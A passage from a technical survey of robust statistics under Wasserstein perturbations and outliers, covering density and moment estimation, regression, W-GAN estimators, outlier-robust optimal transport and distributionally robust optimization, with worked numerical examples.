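Chao and Dobriban conjectured in 2023 that the upper bound was sharp. Neither bound is sharp, though the upper one was closer. Dobriban found both improvements over a few weeks from October 2025 using the language model GPT-5 Pro. The idea of arguing along the transport path with the Benamou–Brenier formula came from the model's output, which also contained wrong references and skipped steps. The hardest skipped step was showing that the density of the moving mass stays bounded for norms other than the Euclidean one. One printed extract of the output has the constant 2c where the calculation gives 2/c, but the general version of the lemma in the same paper has the correct constant.

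Small perturbations affect density estimates more than estimates of the mean. With n = 10,000, σ = 1 and the same s, d and r, perturbations start to dominate the error of the mean at ρ ≈ 0.01 and the error of the density at ρ ≈ n^(−0.7) ≈ 0.0016. At ρ = 0.01 the best bandwidth is of order 0.27, compared with 0.16 without perturbations. The problem is worse in higher dimensions. For d = 10 the exponent of ρ in the risk falls from 8/7 to 1/2, so the risk at ρ = 0.01 is of order 0.1. A higher order r helps because it prevents the adversary from concentrating the budget on the few observations near x₀.

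Dobriban contrasts the success of plain smoothing here with its sensitivity under Huber contamination. The contrast is weaker for a density at a point than for a mean, because a bounded kernel limits each outlier's effect. If a fraction ε of the data are outliers, they do the most harm when they cluster around x₀, adding about ε/h to the estimate in one dimension. Balancing this against the smoothing bias, of order hˢ, gives a squared error of order ε^(2s/(s+1)). Liu and Gao's *Density estimation with contamination* proves that this is the minimax order of the squared error due to arbitrary outliers. A kernel estimator with a wider window therefore works under both kinds of contamination.

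In both cases the right window depends on the smoothness s and the amount of contamination, and an analyst rarely knows either. For outliers, Liu and Gao show that not knowing one of the two increases the error by only a logarithmic factor, but no estimator can adapt to both at once.

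## Regression and second moments under Wasserstein perturbations

The sample mean and the kernel density estimator both average a function whose slope is bounded. A second moment averages X², whose slope grows with X. Moving a reading from 0 to 1 adds 1 to its square, but moving it from 100 to 101 adds 201. A bound on W_1 therefore limits the change in the mean but not in the second moment. Moving a share ρ/t of the mass from 0 to t shifts the distribution by exactly ρ in W_1 and raises the second moment by ρt, which grows without bound as t increases.

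Least squares has the same problem. A linear rule that predicts Y from X with coefficients θ has expected squared error E(Y − ⟨X, θ⟩)², which is 1 + ‖θ‖² times the second moment of the vector (X, Y) along the direction (−θ, 1). Dobriban credits two groups with starting the study of estimation under Wasserstein contamination, and both worked on these tasks under W_1.

### How much an adversary can hide

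Suppose every observed reading is 0. The clean readings may all have been 0, or an adversary may have moved a share ρ/t of them from t to 0. Without assumptions on the clean distribution, t can be arbitrarily large, so no estimator of the second moment has bounded error.

A limit on the tails of the clean distribution removes this difficulty. Suppose the analyst knows that E|X|ᵏ ≤ σᵏ for some k. The hidden mass then has to satisfy (ρ/t) × tᵏ ≤ σᵏ, so t is at most (σᵏ/ρ)^(1/(k−1)), and the largest second moment an adversary can hide this way is

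ρt = σ^(1 + 1/(k−1)) × ρ^(1 − 1/(k−1)).

For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01 this gives the following values.

| Moment with a known bound, k | Distance t | Share of mass moved | Hidden second moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.22% | 0.046 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.52% | 0.019 |

Any estimate differs from at least one of the two possible clean second moments by at least half the value in the last column. With only a second-moment bound, the data don't help at all, because the adversary can hide any second moment the bound allows.

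Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, prove that for k > 2, in any dimension and with unlimited data, some estimator has error within a constant factor of this amount. They also state the matching lower bound, but their printed proof puts all the clean mass at one distant point, which violates the moment condition when ρ is small. The example above puts only a small share of the mass at t, so it satisfies the condition, and it gives the same rate.

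### The minimum-distance estimator

Let 𝒢 be the set of distributions that the analyst considers possible for the clean data, for example all those with E|⟨v, X⟩|ᵏ ≤ σᵏ for every unit vector v. The minimum-distance estimator finds the distribution Q in 𝒢 closest to the observed distribution P′ and returns the second moments of Q. David Donoho and Richard Liu analysed such estimators in 1988.

The clean distribution P belongs to 𝒢 and lies within ρ of P′, so Q, the member of 𝒢 closest to P′, also lies within ρ of P′. By the triangle inequality, W_1(P, Q) ≤ 2ρ. The error is therefore at most the modulus of continuity, the largest difference in second moments between any two members of 𝒢 within 2ρ of each other. The adversary may choose a P′ outside 𝒢, but the modulus involves only pairs inside it. The estimator needs σ and k but not ρ.

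The modulus is nearly the best possible bound. If two members of 𝒢 are at distance 2ρ, moving all the mass halfway along an optimal coupling between them gives a distribution within ρ of both. An adversary can produce this distribution from either one, so every estimator has an error, for at least one of them, of at least half the difference between their values of the estimated quantity.

### Friendly perturbations and the midpoint lemma

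We still have to bound the modulus. Two distributions at a small W_1 distance can have very different second moments, so the bound must use the fact that both belong to 𝒢. Zhu and colleagues do this by splitting the transport between the two distributions into two parts, each of which changes the second moments only slightly.

Let f be a real-valued function of the data, here f(x) = ⟨v, x⟩² for a unit vector v. A distribution R is a friendly perturbation of P for f if some coupling of X from P with Y from R has a small average distance E‖X − Y‖ and always places f(Y) between f(X) and the mean of f under R. Such a perturbation only moves values of f towards their new mean, whereas an adversary who throws a few points far out pushes their values away from it.

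The midpoint lemma states that if W_1(P₁, P₂) is less than c, then a single distribution R is a friendly perturbation of both P₁ and P₂, of size at most c in each case. To build R, we take an optimal coupling, fix a level u, and move each point x in a straight line towards its partner y until f equals u. If f never reaches u, the point ends at whichever of x and y has the value of f closer to u. Let μ(u) be the resulting mean of f. As u rises, u − μ(u) rises continuously from −∞ to ∞, so some u equals μ(u). At that level, every point has moved towards the mean of f, whether it started from x or from y, and it has moved no further than the distance between x and y.

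In the earlier brightness example, let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions at hospitals A and B, and take the relay coupling, which moves 0.2 of the mass from 0 to 1 and 0.2 from 1 to 3. For f(x) = x², the right level is u = 2.625. The mass moving from 0 reaches 1, since its square stays below 2.625, while the mass moving from 1 toward 3 stops at √2.625 ≈ 1.62.

| Distribution | Second moment | Cost of moving to R |
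| --- | --- | --- |
| P₁ | 2.1 | 0.324 |
| R | 2.625 | 0 |
| P₂ | 3.9 | 0.276 |

The two costs add up to 0.6, the W_1 distance between P₁ and P₂.

### Resilience

Zhu and colleagues call a distribution resilient if friendly perturbations of limited cost barely change the quantity of interest. For second moments, the condition is that for every unit vector v and every friendly perturbation R of cost up to 2ρ,

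|E_P⟨v, X⟩² − E_R⟨v, X⟩²| ≤ λ.

If P₁ and P₂ both satisfy this and lie within 2ρ of each other, their second-moment matrices differ by at most 2λ in spectral norm, the largest difference along any direction. Let v be the direction in which the matrices differ most, and let R be the midpoint for v. The second moments of P₁ and P₂ along v are each within λ of R's, so the modulus is at most 2λ.

Bounded moments imply resilience. A friendly perturbation can lower the second moment by pulling in the tails. Points within distance t of the origin contribute at most about ρt to the change, and points beyond t contribute at most about σᵏ/t^(k−2), because the moment bound allows little mass there. These bounds are equal at the same t as in the table above, which gives the same rate. Friendly perturbations can also raise the second moment, but no point may then move past the mean, and the change is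 only of order σρ + ρ².

The error also never exceeds a constant multiple of σ², however large ρ is, because the clean and projected distributions both have second moments of at most σ².

### From distributions to samples

The analyst has only the empirical distribution of n perturbed observations. If the distribution they were drawn from has a density in d dimensions, the W_1 distance between the two distributions shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d). At d = 100, reaching a distance of 0.1 would take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ observations.

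Zhu and colleagues replace W_1 with a weaker distance. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, W_1 is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of a 1-Lipschitz function. The weaker distance allows only functions of the form ⟨v, x⟩ and max(0, ⟨v, x⟩ − a), for vectors v of length at most 1 and any threshold a. Each of these functions depends on the data along only one direction, so the distance's sampling error is of order σ√(d/n) plus a term that doesn't depend on d. For k = 3, d = 100, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, about 10,000 observations are enough, up to constants.

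The modulus grows by at most a constant factor under the weaker distance, even though more pairs of distributions count as close. The proof again uses friendly perturbations. Suppose two distributions on the line have the same mean and lie within ρ of each other in the weaker distance. We can pull each tail of one of them in to a threshold, using a perturbation of size ρ per tail, so that its average of max(0, x − a) is no larger than the other distribution's for any a. Every convex function on the line is a weighted combination of such functions and straight lines, so the same ordering holds for x². If the means differ, a further small perturbation aligns them, and the total perturbation stays below 7ρ.

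The resulting bound has the same form as before, with ρ replaced by

(C/δ) × (ρ + σ√(d/n) + σ/√(n^(1−1/k))),

where C is a constant and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds. The factor 1/δ is costly. For k = 3, going from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies the error bound by about 3.2. The bound is also slow when the data are clean. With k = 4 and ρ = 0 it shrinks like n^(−1/4), while the ordinary sample second moment has an error of order n^(−1/2).

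A different version of the estimator avoids the slow rate. It keeps W_1 itself but estimates the clean sample instead of the clean distribution. For k = 4 it moves the observed points x_i to new points y_i, minimising the average of ‖x_i − y_i‖ subject to the fourth moment of the y_i being at most 2σ⁴ in every direction. Suppose again that an adversary moves one of 10,000 readings from 0 to 100, and that the original readings had second moment 1 and fourth moment 3, as standard normal data would. The move doubles the sample second moment. With σ⁴ = 3, the estimator pulls that reading back to about 13, leaves the others unchanged and gives a second moment of 1.017.

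This version needs on the order of (d log d)^(k/2) samples, or about d² for k = 4, but it has an efficiently solvable convex relaxation, provided that the moment bound has a sum-of-squares certificate. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the first estimator under W_1 perturbations that is efficient in both data and computation.

### Regression when predictors and outcomes both move

For regression, Zhu and colleagues draw pairs (X, Y) at random and let the adversary move both parts of a pair. The cost is the Euclidean length of the combined move. Let θ be the best coefficients for the clean data and Z = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ the residual. They assume that

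- the k-th moment of (X, Z) is at most σ₁ᵏ in every direction, for some k > 2,
- E Z² is at most σ₂²,
- ‖θ‖ is at most B, where B ≥ 1.

The estimator projects the observed distribution onto the set with these properties and reports the least-squares coefficients of the projection. With unlimited data, the expected squared prediction error on clean pairs is at most

σ₂² + C B² × [ σ₁^(1 + 1/(k−1)) (Bρ)^(1 − 1/(k−1)) + (Bρ)² ].

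The error approaches the noise level σ₂² as ρ goes to zero. The products Bρ appear because moving a predictor by one unit can change the residual by B units. Large coefficients make the bound very weak. With k = 3, σ₁ = 1, ρ = 0.01 and C left out, the extra term is about 0.1 when B = 1 and about 33 when B = 10.

A limit on the coefficients is necessary even with normal predictors and no noise. Let X be standard normal and Y = 100X. An adversary who multiplies every X by 1.0125 and leaves Y alone moves the points by 0.01 on average, and the observed points then lie exactly on a line of slope 98.8. Uncorrupted data from a line of slope 98.8 would look the same. Estimating the slope as the midpoint of the two slopes gives an error of 0.62 in either case, and an expected squared prediction error of about 0.38. If the true slope is 1,000, the same attack raises the expected squared prediction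 error to about 38. This lower bound grows like B²ρ², while the upper bound contains B⁴ρ², so the exact dependence of the error on B remains undetermined.

Most of this trouble comes from measuring errors vertically. The perpendicular distance between steep lines is tiny, and Zhu and colleagues show that total least squares, which minimises perpendicular distances, needs no bound on the coefficients.

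### Regression when only the outcomes move

Chao and Dobriban study a more benign problem. The predictors form a known, unperturbed n × d matrix **X** with linearly independent columns. The clean outcomes are Y = **X**θ + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ² and is uncorrelated across observations. The analyst sees perturbed outcomes Y′. The W_2 distance between the distributions of Y and Y′, each treated as one vector of length n, is at most √n ρ. The loss is the average squared error of the fitted values, ‖**X**(θ̂ − θ)‖²/n.

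For this loss, ordinary least squares is exactly minimax for every ρ, with risk

(ρ + σ√(d/n))².

The upper bound uses the fact that least squares projects the outcomes onto the column space of **X**, and a projection never lengthens a vector. Perturbing the outcomes by √n × ρ in root mean square therefore moves the fitted values by at most √n × ρ, or ρ after averaging over observations. The clean fitted values have a root-mean-square error of σ√(d/n), so by the triangle inequality the total error is at most σ√(d/n) + ρ. When **X** is a single column of ones, d = 1 and the problem is to estimate a mean under coordinated perturbations, which has the same formula.

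The worst perturbation increases the error that least squares already makes by adding ρ√n/(σ√d) times the difference between the clean fitted values and **X**θ to the outcomes. With n = 100, d = 5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this multiplies the error by 1.45 and raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.105. Like the corresponding perturbation for means, it requires an adversary who knows θ and all the outcomes.

Coefficients are more sensitive to perturbations than predictions are. Chao and Dobriban show that least squares is within a factor of four of the best squared error for θ. However, the part of the root-mean-square error due to the perturbation is √n × ρ divided by the smallest singular value of **X**, so it is large when predictors nearly duplicate each other. For two standardised predictors with correlation 0.99, this part is 10ρ, while the fitted values move by at most ρ.

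Chao and Dobriban need no bound on the coefficients or on higher moments, for two reasons. First, their predictors are fixed, so the fit is a linear function of the outcomes, and a small change in the outcomes causes a proportionally small change in the fit. If the predictors could also move, the adversary could change the slope itself, as in the example of the steep line. Second, they use W_2, which weights each move of an outcome by its squared distance, and the damage to a squared error grows at the same rate. W_1 weights moves only by distance, so the adversary can move a small fraction of the outcomes very far, as it did for the mean, and plain least squares has no finite guarantee.

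The theorem that applies depends on whether the measurement error is in the response or the predictors. If a hospital records patients' ages exactly but measures their blood pressure with a faulty machine, the fixed-design result covers a regression of blood pressure on age. If the hospital uses the faulty readings to predict something else, only the weaker guarantees apply.

### Estimators based on Wasserstein GANs

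Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, make the much stronger assumption that the clean data are normal, and obtain better rates under W_1. Their estimator trains a Wasserstein GAN whose generator is the normal family, with f chosen from a class of small neural networks. The estimate is the parameter, for example a covariance matrix, that minimizes how well the best f separates the model from the observed data. This is again a minimum-distance estimator with a weakened W_1, but it projects onto a parametric family, which is simpler than 𝒢.

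The networks begin with a layer of sigmoids, S-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1, and weight limits keep the whole network bounded and Lipschitz. The Lipschitz property limits how much the average of f can change when many observations move slightly. Because the network is bounded, an observation moved very far out has no more influence than one at a moderate distance.

For a normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues lie between two known positive constants, the error in spectral norm is of order

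max{ √(d/n), ρ },

and Liu and Loh prove that no estimator has a better rate. The estimate of the mean has the same rate. The upper bound contains a factor 2ᴸ for a network of L layers, so a deeper network only weakens the guarantee.

The error grows linearly in ρ, compared with √ρ for clean distributions that have only a bounded third moment. The adversary cannot hide mass in the tails, because the analyst knows their shape from the bulk of the data, but can still stretch one normal distribution into another. Two normal distributions on the line with mean zero are 0.80 × |σ₁ − σ₂| apart in W_1, so at ρ = 0.0001 the adversary can hide an error of about 0.00025 in a variance near 1, compared with 0.005 in the example with a bounded third moment.

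Known structure reduces the sampling error but not the effect of the perturbation. If at most m of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero, and the first layer of the network uses at most m coordinates at a time, the term √(d/n) becomes √(m log(d/m)/n). With d = n = 1,000 and m = 10, this term falls from 1 to 0.21, while the other term remains ρ. Similar results hold for covariance matrices that are sparse or have nonzero entries only near the diagonal. Liu and Loh also extend the rates for means and covariances to elliptical distributions, which share the symmetry of the normal but can have heavier tails.

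Liu and Loh's regression model has normal predictors, and outcomes that are normal with variance 1 around a linear function of the predictors. Chao and Dobriban report that their own rates for fixed predictors are consistent with Liu and Loh's rates for this model.

Liu and Loh consider the projection in the 2019 version of Zhu and colleagues' work infeasible in practice because the set 𝒢 is so complex. Their own theorems concern the exact solution of their training problem, and no theory guarantees that training a neural network finds it. The support for the trained estimators comes from simulations.

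### Later work

*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) notes that Liu and Loh also studied covariance estimation and regression on data with both outliers and small perturbations. The 2024 paper considers the same combination of corruptions, but with a stronger adversary.

Ding, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, return to the linear model without outliers. The measurements are a linear function of an unknown random parameter, plus noise. The analyst knows the distributions of the parameter and the noise only up to a Wasserstein distance and wants the estimator with the lowest worst-case error. Such a problem is much easier if it has a saddle point, which is an estimator and a choice of distributions such that the estimator is best for those distributions and the distributions are worst for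 that estimator.

Ding and colleagues prove that a saddle point always exists when the Wasserstein radii are small enough, and they give a counterexample showing that one may not exist for larger radii. Checking whether one exists reduces to a problem with finitely many unknowns. When there is none, they look for the best linear estimator. Its worst-case error is an upper bound on the lowest that any estimator can achieve, but a nonlinear estimator may have a lower one.

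## Data with both small perturbations and outliers

The guarantees so far hold only if the observed data lie within some distance ρ of the clean data, and a single bad record can break this condition. Suppose a hospital stores 1,000 blood pressure readings and a clerk types one reading of 120 as 12,000. The sample mean rises by 11.88. No reading has fallen, so W_1 between the correct and the stored readings is also 11.88, and W_2 is about 375. A Wasserstein ball of radius 5 around the stored readings would therefore not contain the correct ones. Changing the order r doesn't help, because W_r is never smaller than the gap between the means. Moving one of n records by more than nρ thus always puts the clean sample outside a ball of radius ρ around the observed data.

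### Choosing the radius to exclude the outliers

Chen and Paschalidis argue that a suitable radius solves this problem. By their mixture result from earlier, the clean distribution P lies εD from the observed mixture in W_1 and the outlying distribution Q lies (1 − ε)D from it, where D is the distance between P and Q. A W_1 ball around the mixture therefore contains P and excludes Q exactly when

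εD ≤ ρ < (1 − ε)D.

Such a radius exists only if ε is below one half. In their earlier example with ε = 0.2, any radius from 0.19 up to 0.76 works.

The inequality is correct, but an analyst needs to know D to use it. With 1% outliers at D = 10, the radius must lie between 0.1 and 9.9. At D = 1,000, it must be at least 10, so no single radius suits both cases. Sampling error narrows the range. If the empirical distribution lies a distance s from the mixture, a radius is guaranteed to work only if it is at least εD + s and below (1 − ε)D − s, and in high dimension s is large. W_2 requires a larger minimum radius. If P and Q are point masses, P lies √ε × D from the mixture, which is 0.1D for 1% outliers instead of 0.01D.

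Excluding Q from the ball also achieves little, because the ball still contains distributions with more outliers than the data. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, two mixtures of P and Q whose outlier shares differ by u are a distance uD apart. The smallest ball that contains P has radius εD, so it also contains the mixture with an outlier share of 2ε. Training a model for the worst case over this ball therefore prepares it for twice as many outliers as the data contain.

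Sometimes the ball does not change the estimate. Suppose we estimate a typical value θ by minimising the average of |X − θ|. Over a W_1 ball of radius ρ, the worst-case average is the observed average plus ρ, whatever θ is, so the best θ is still the median of the observed data. The median's resistance to outliers comes from the absolute loss, not from the ball.

### Leaving some mass unmatched

Outliers distort W_r because a coupling has to match all the mass, including mass that doesn't belong in the data. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, drop this requirement. To compute their outlier-robust distance W_r^ε(P, Q), we

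- delete a mass of ε from P and a mass of ε from Q,
- rescale what remains of each to a total mass of 1,
- compute W_r between the two rescaled distributions,
- choose the deletions that make the result as small as possible.

In the blood pressure example, ε = 0.001 is the mass of one record. Deleting the 12,000 from the stored readings and the true 120 from the correct ones leaves two identical sets, so the robust distance is 0. If the machine had also read 2 units too high for every other patient, the ordinary W_1 would be 13.9 and the robust distance would be at most 2.

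In the earlier brightness example, the readings 0, 1 and 3 have masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at hospital A and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 at hospital B. Deletion changes the distance even though neither hospital has obvious outliers. For ε = 0.1 and r = 1, the best choice deletes 0.1 at reading 0 from A and 0.1 at reading 3 from B. A mass of 0.1 still has to travel 3 units, which gives 0.3 before rescaling and 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 after, compared with 0.6 without deletion. For ε = 0.2, the distance is 0, because 0.2 is the total variation distance and we can delete every difference between the hospitals. Distinct distributions can therefore be at distance 0, so W_r^ε is not a distance in the strict sense.

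The definition follows from the Huber model. If the observed distribution is (1 − ε)P + εR, then removing εR and rescaling gives P. W_r^ε between two contaminated distributions is therefore the smallest W_r between any two clean distributions that could have produced them, so it never exceeds the clean distance. Nietert and colleagues prove that it has the smallest worst-case relative error among all substitutes for W_r that never exceed the clean distance. If we also allow substitutes that sometimes exceed it, the error of W_r^ε is still within a factor of two of the best.

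### The dual and its penalty

On a bounded space, the robust distance has almost the same Kantorovich dual as W_r, with the same limit on the loading prices f and the unloading prices g:

(1 − ε) × W_r^ε(P, Q)ʳ = max { E f(X) + E g(Y) − ε × (max f − min f) }.

Adding a constant to f and subtracting it from g changes nothing, so we can centre f around zero. The penalty then equals 2ε times the sup norm of f (its largest absolute value).

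To prove this, Nietert and colleagues replace deletion with addition. Deleting mass from P has the same effect, up to a scaling factor, as adding mass to Q where P has too much. Addition is easier because the added mass can go anywhere. To make the average of f as low as possible, we add all of the mass ε to P where f is lowest, which contributes ε × min f. Adding mass ε to Q likewise contributes ε × min g. The unloading price g(y) is at most −f(y), since transport from y to itself costs nothing, and min g is exactly −max f. The total contribution is therefore −ε × (max f − min f).

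In the brightness example with r = 1, the dual potentials f(x) = −x and g(y) = y give 0.6 before the penalty. The range of f is 3, so the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Subtracting it leaves 0.3, which matches the 0.9 × 0.33 ≈ 0.3 from the deletion.

The penalty also explains why distant outliers stop mattering. For r = 1, f can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Extending the range of f by one unit towards a group of outliers with mass ε′ raises the unpenalized dual objective by at most ε′ and the penalty by ε. If ε′ is at most ε, this doesn't increase the penalized objective, however far away the outliers are.

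This makes the distance easy to use in a Wasserstein GAN. For each batch, the training code subtracts from the objective ε times the difference between the largest and smallest outputs of the network that represents f. Nietert and colleagues use this change to train image generators on contaminated datasets.

### The error that outliers leave behind

A robust distance doesn't make outliers harmless, because some of them look like genuine data. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, consider data with both kinds of corruption. An adversary first moves the clean distribution P by at most ρ in W_r, which may shift every point a little, and then replaces a share ε of the mass with anything. This is equivalent to saying that the robust distance between the observed distribution and P is at most ρ. (They skip the rescaling step, which multiplies the distance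 by (1 − ε)^(1/r).)

As in the previous section, the analyst assumes that P belongs to some set 𝒢 and picks the member of 𝒢 closest to the observed distribution, now in the robust distance. For ε up to 0.49, the W_r distance between this estimate and P is at most a constant times

ρ + τ,

where τ is the largest W_r distance by which deleting a share 2ε of the mass can move a member of 𝒢. The previous section measured resilience by perturbing a distribution towards its mean, and here we measure it by deletion.

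How large τ is depends on the tails. Suppose every P in 𝒢 has E‖X − m‖^q ≤ σ^q, where m is its mean and q > r. By Hölder's inequality, a share ε of the mass contributes at most σʳ × ε^(1 − r/q) to the average r-th power of the distance from the mean. Taking the r-th root, τ is of order

σ × ε^(1/r − 1/q).

No estimator can do better than this order. If the clean distribution puts a mass of ε at distance σ × ε^(−1/q) from the origin and the rest at the origin, an adversary can move that mass to the origin. The data are then indistinguishable from clean data that were entirely at the origin. The two possible clean distributions are σ × ε^(1/r − 1/q) apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least half that distance for one of them.

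For σ = 1 and 1% outliers, the formula gives the following values.

| Bounded moment, q | Error in W_1 | Error in W_2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.18 |

When r = q = 2, the exponent is zero and the error doesn't shrink as ε goes to zero, because a tiny share of the mass can account for a fixed part of the variance if it is far enough from the mean.

The error also grows with the dimension. If we assume only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, then E‖X − m‖² can be as large as d, so σ can be as large as √d and the W_1 error can be of order √(dε). With d = 100 and 1% outliers, √(dε) = 1, which is the largest standard deviation a single coordinate can have.

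### Estimating a mean under both corruptions

An analyst who needs only the mean can avoid the dimension factor. In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Thanasis Pittas and Ankit Pensia show this for a stronger adversary than the one above. Earlier work by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee limited the average Euclidean length of the small moves to ρ. Pittas and Pensia limit only the average move in each direction:

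(1/n) Σ |⟨v, x′_i − x_i⟩| ≤ ρ for every v of length 1.

Independent normal noise with standard deviation ρ in each coordinate satisfies this condition, up to sampling error, because it moves points by about 0.8ρ on average in any one direction. But each point moves a Euclidean distance of about ρ√d, which is 100ρ when d = 10,000, so a guarantee in terms of Euclidean distance would be about a hundred times weaker.

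On their own, these small perturbations are harmless, since they shift the sample mean by at most ρ. Outliers alone are also manageable. If a fraction ε of the data are outliers at distance t in one direction, they shift the mean by εt but add about εt² to the variance in that direction. With 1% outliers at distance 100, the mean shifts by 1 and the variance rises by about 100, which is easy to detect. Filtering algorithms use this fact. They start with equal weights on all points, find the direction in which the data vary most, lower the weights of the points furthest out in that direction, and repeat until they have removed slightly more weight than the outliers could account for. If no direction has a variance much above 1, then εt² is at most of order 1, so the remaining outliers shift the mean by at most about √ε.

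Combining the two corruptions could make this method fail, because perturbations that are small on average can also inflate the variance. If an adversary moves one of 10,000 genuine records by 1,000, the average move is 0.1, but the variance rises by about 100. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee suspected that no fast algorithm could reach the best possible error under both corruptions for some well-behaved distributions.

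Pittas and Pensia prove that existing algorithms still work on such data. These algorithms need the clean points to be stable, which means that deleting any share ε of them moves the mean by at most some δ and leaves the covariance matrix within δ²/ε of the identity. After the perturbations, the whole sample may no longer be stable, but it still contains a large stable subset, and the algorithm can treat the other points as outliers. This is easy to see in a single direction, where at most a share ε of the points have moved by more than ρ/ε. The average squared move of the rest is at most ρ × ρ/ε = ρ²/ε, which is the amount that stability allows when δ is about ρ. The hard part is finding one subset that works in all directions.

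The only change to the algorithm is to raise its tolerance from δ to a constant times δ + ρ. If the share of outliers is small enough, the algorithm's error is at most a constant times the sum of ρ, a sampling error of order √(d/n) (with an extra factor of √(log d) in the first two rows below), and an outlier term that depends on the clean distribution.

| Clean distribution | Part due to outliers | At ε = 0.01 |
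| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance at most the identity | √ε | 0.1 |
| Identity covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Identity covariance, sub-Gaussian tails | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 |

These rates are optimal up to constants and the √(log d) factor. The outlier terms do not grow with d. The multivariate trimmed mean reaches the same error, but its running time grows exponentially with d. The analyst needs upper bounds on ε and ρ to set the tolerance.

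### Training a model on data with both corruptions

In ordinary Wasserstein DRO, an analyst picks the model with the lowest worst-case average loss over a ball around the observed data. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee replace the ball with the set of all distributions in 𝒢 whose robust distance from the observed distribution is at most ρ. Without the restriction to 𝒢, the set would include distributions with a share ε of their mass arbitrarily far away, and an unbounded loss would have an infinite worst case.

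Their guarantee concerns the excess risk, which is how much more the chosen model loses on clean data than the best model does. If the best model's loss is L-Lipschitz in the data and r = 1, the excess risk is at most

L × (2ρ/(1 − ε) + 2τ).

The proof first bounds the chosen model's clean loss by its worst-case loss, using the fact that the clean distribution belongs to the ambiguity set. The chosen model minimizes worst-case loss, so its worst-case loss is at most the best model's. Every distribution in the set lies within 2ρ/(1 − ε) + 2τ of the clean one in W_1, so the best model's worst-case loss exceeds its clean loss by at most L times this distance. The only Lipschitz constant in the bound is the best model's, so a complicated model elsewhere in the class doesn't weaken it.

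If the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, the bound is of order L(ρ + √(dε)). With sub-Gaussian tails, it is of order L(ρ + ε√(d + log(1/ε))). For d = 10 and 1% outliers, the outlier terms in parentheses are 0.32 and 0.038. Nietert and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for r = 1 when an adversary can choose the class of Lipschitz losses. For r = 2, they assume a smooth loss instead, and the bound uses the root-mean-square slope of the loss under the clean distribution, which can be much smaller than L. If the losses depend on the data only through k linear features, k replaces d. For example, a linear regression loss depends only on the prediction and the outcome, so k = 2 and the bound need not grow with the number of predictors.

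To make the problem computable, they first compute a rough robust estimate z₀ of the mean and then let 𝒢 contain the distributions with E‖Z − z₀‖² ≤ σ². The worst-case loss is then the minimum, over two numbers λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0, of

λ₁σ² + λ₂ρʳ + (average score of the highest-scoring share 1 − ε of the data),

where the score of a data point x is the largest value over z of ℓ(z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − x‖ʳ, and ℓ is the loss. For suitable convex losses this becomes a finite convex problem. Nietert and colleagues report that the method beats ordinary Wasserstein DRO on simple regression and classification tasks with contaminated data.

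Outliers usually have high losses, but the λ₁ term lowers their scores, so keeping the highest scores does no harm. Suppose 99 readings are 0 and one is 1,000, the loss is |x|, ρ is 0, z₀ is 0 and σ is 1. Since ρ is 0, λ₂ can be as large as we like, so every point stays where it is. With λ₁ = 0.001, the outlier's score is 1,000 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 0, the same as every other reading's, and the worst-case loss is only 0.001. Without a moment bound, λ₁ would be 0. The average over the highest-scoring 99% would then include the outlier and drop a genuine reading, and the worst-case loss would be 1,000/99 ≈ 10.1, slightly higher than the average loss of 10 on the raw data.

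Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, criticise the method on this ground. They prove that when ρ = 0 and σ goes to infinity, it minimises the average of the largest losses, which is the opposite of ignoring outliers. They also show that mean estimation with squared loss has an infinite worst case for r < 2. Both results are correct but leave out the restriction to 𝒢 that Nietert and colleagues impose. The criticism matters in practice when an analyst has no credible bound on the variance of the clean data.

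### Corrupted training data and a later shift

Li and colleagues also use the Wasserstein ball differently, to describe how new data may differ from the clean training distribution. The clean training data come from a distribution P, and an adversary who has seen them replaces a share ε with arbitrary points. The trained model then has to work on new data whose distribution lies within W_1 distance ρ of P. For example, a hospital might train a model on records with typing errors and then use it with a new scanner. The task reduces to ordinary outlier-robust learning when ρ = 0 and to ordinary Wasserstein DRO when ε = 0.

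They assume the loss is convex and ζ-Lipschitz in the linear prediction ⟨w, x⟩, where w are the model's coefficients. This covers absolute error, the Huber loss, logistic regression and support vector machines, but not squared error, whose worst case over a W_1 ball is infinite. They allow only the predictors to shift after training, and require the clean predictors to have variance at most σ² in every direction. They assume nothing about the labels.

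For these losses, the worst-case loss over the ball is the average clean loss plus ρζ times a norm of w. The outliers affect only the average clean loss, so the algorithm needs to protect only that part. Each update of w uses a weighted average of the predictors, which the algorithm computes with a robust mean estimator like the filter described above. The weights depend on earlier steps, and hence on the outliers, but the estimate is still accurate at every step because, as Li and colleagues prove, multiplying a stable set of points by any bounded weights leaves it stable.

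The output's worst-case loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times σζ‖w*‖√ε, where w* is the vector of best coefficients, if the coefficients have bounded length and the sample size is of order d log d/ε. When σ, ζ and ‖w*‖ are all 1 and 1% of the data are outliers, this bound is 0.1 times the constant in any dimension. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the main paper contains no experiments.

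### Filtering out the suspicious records

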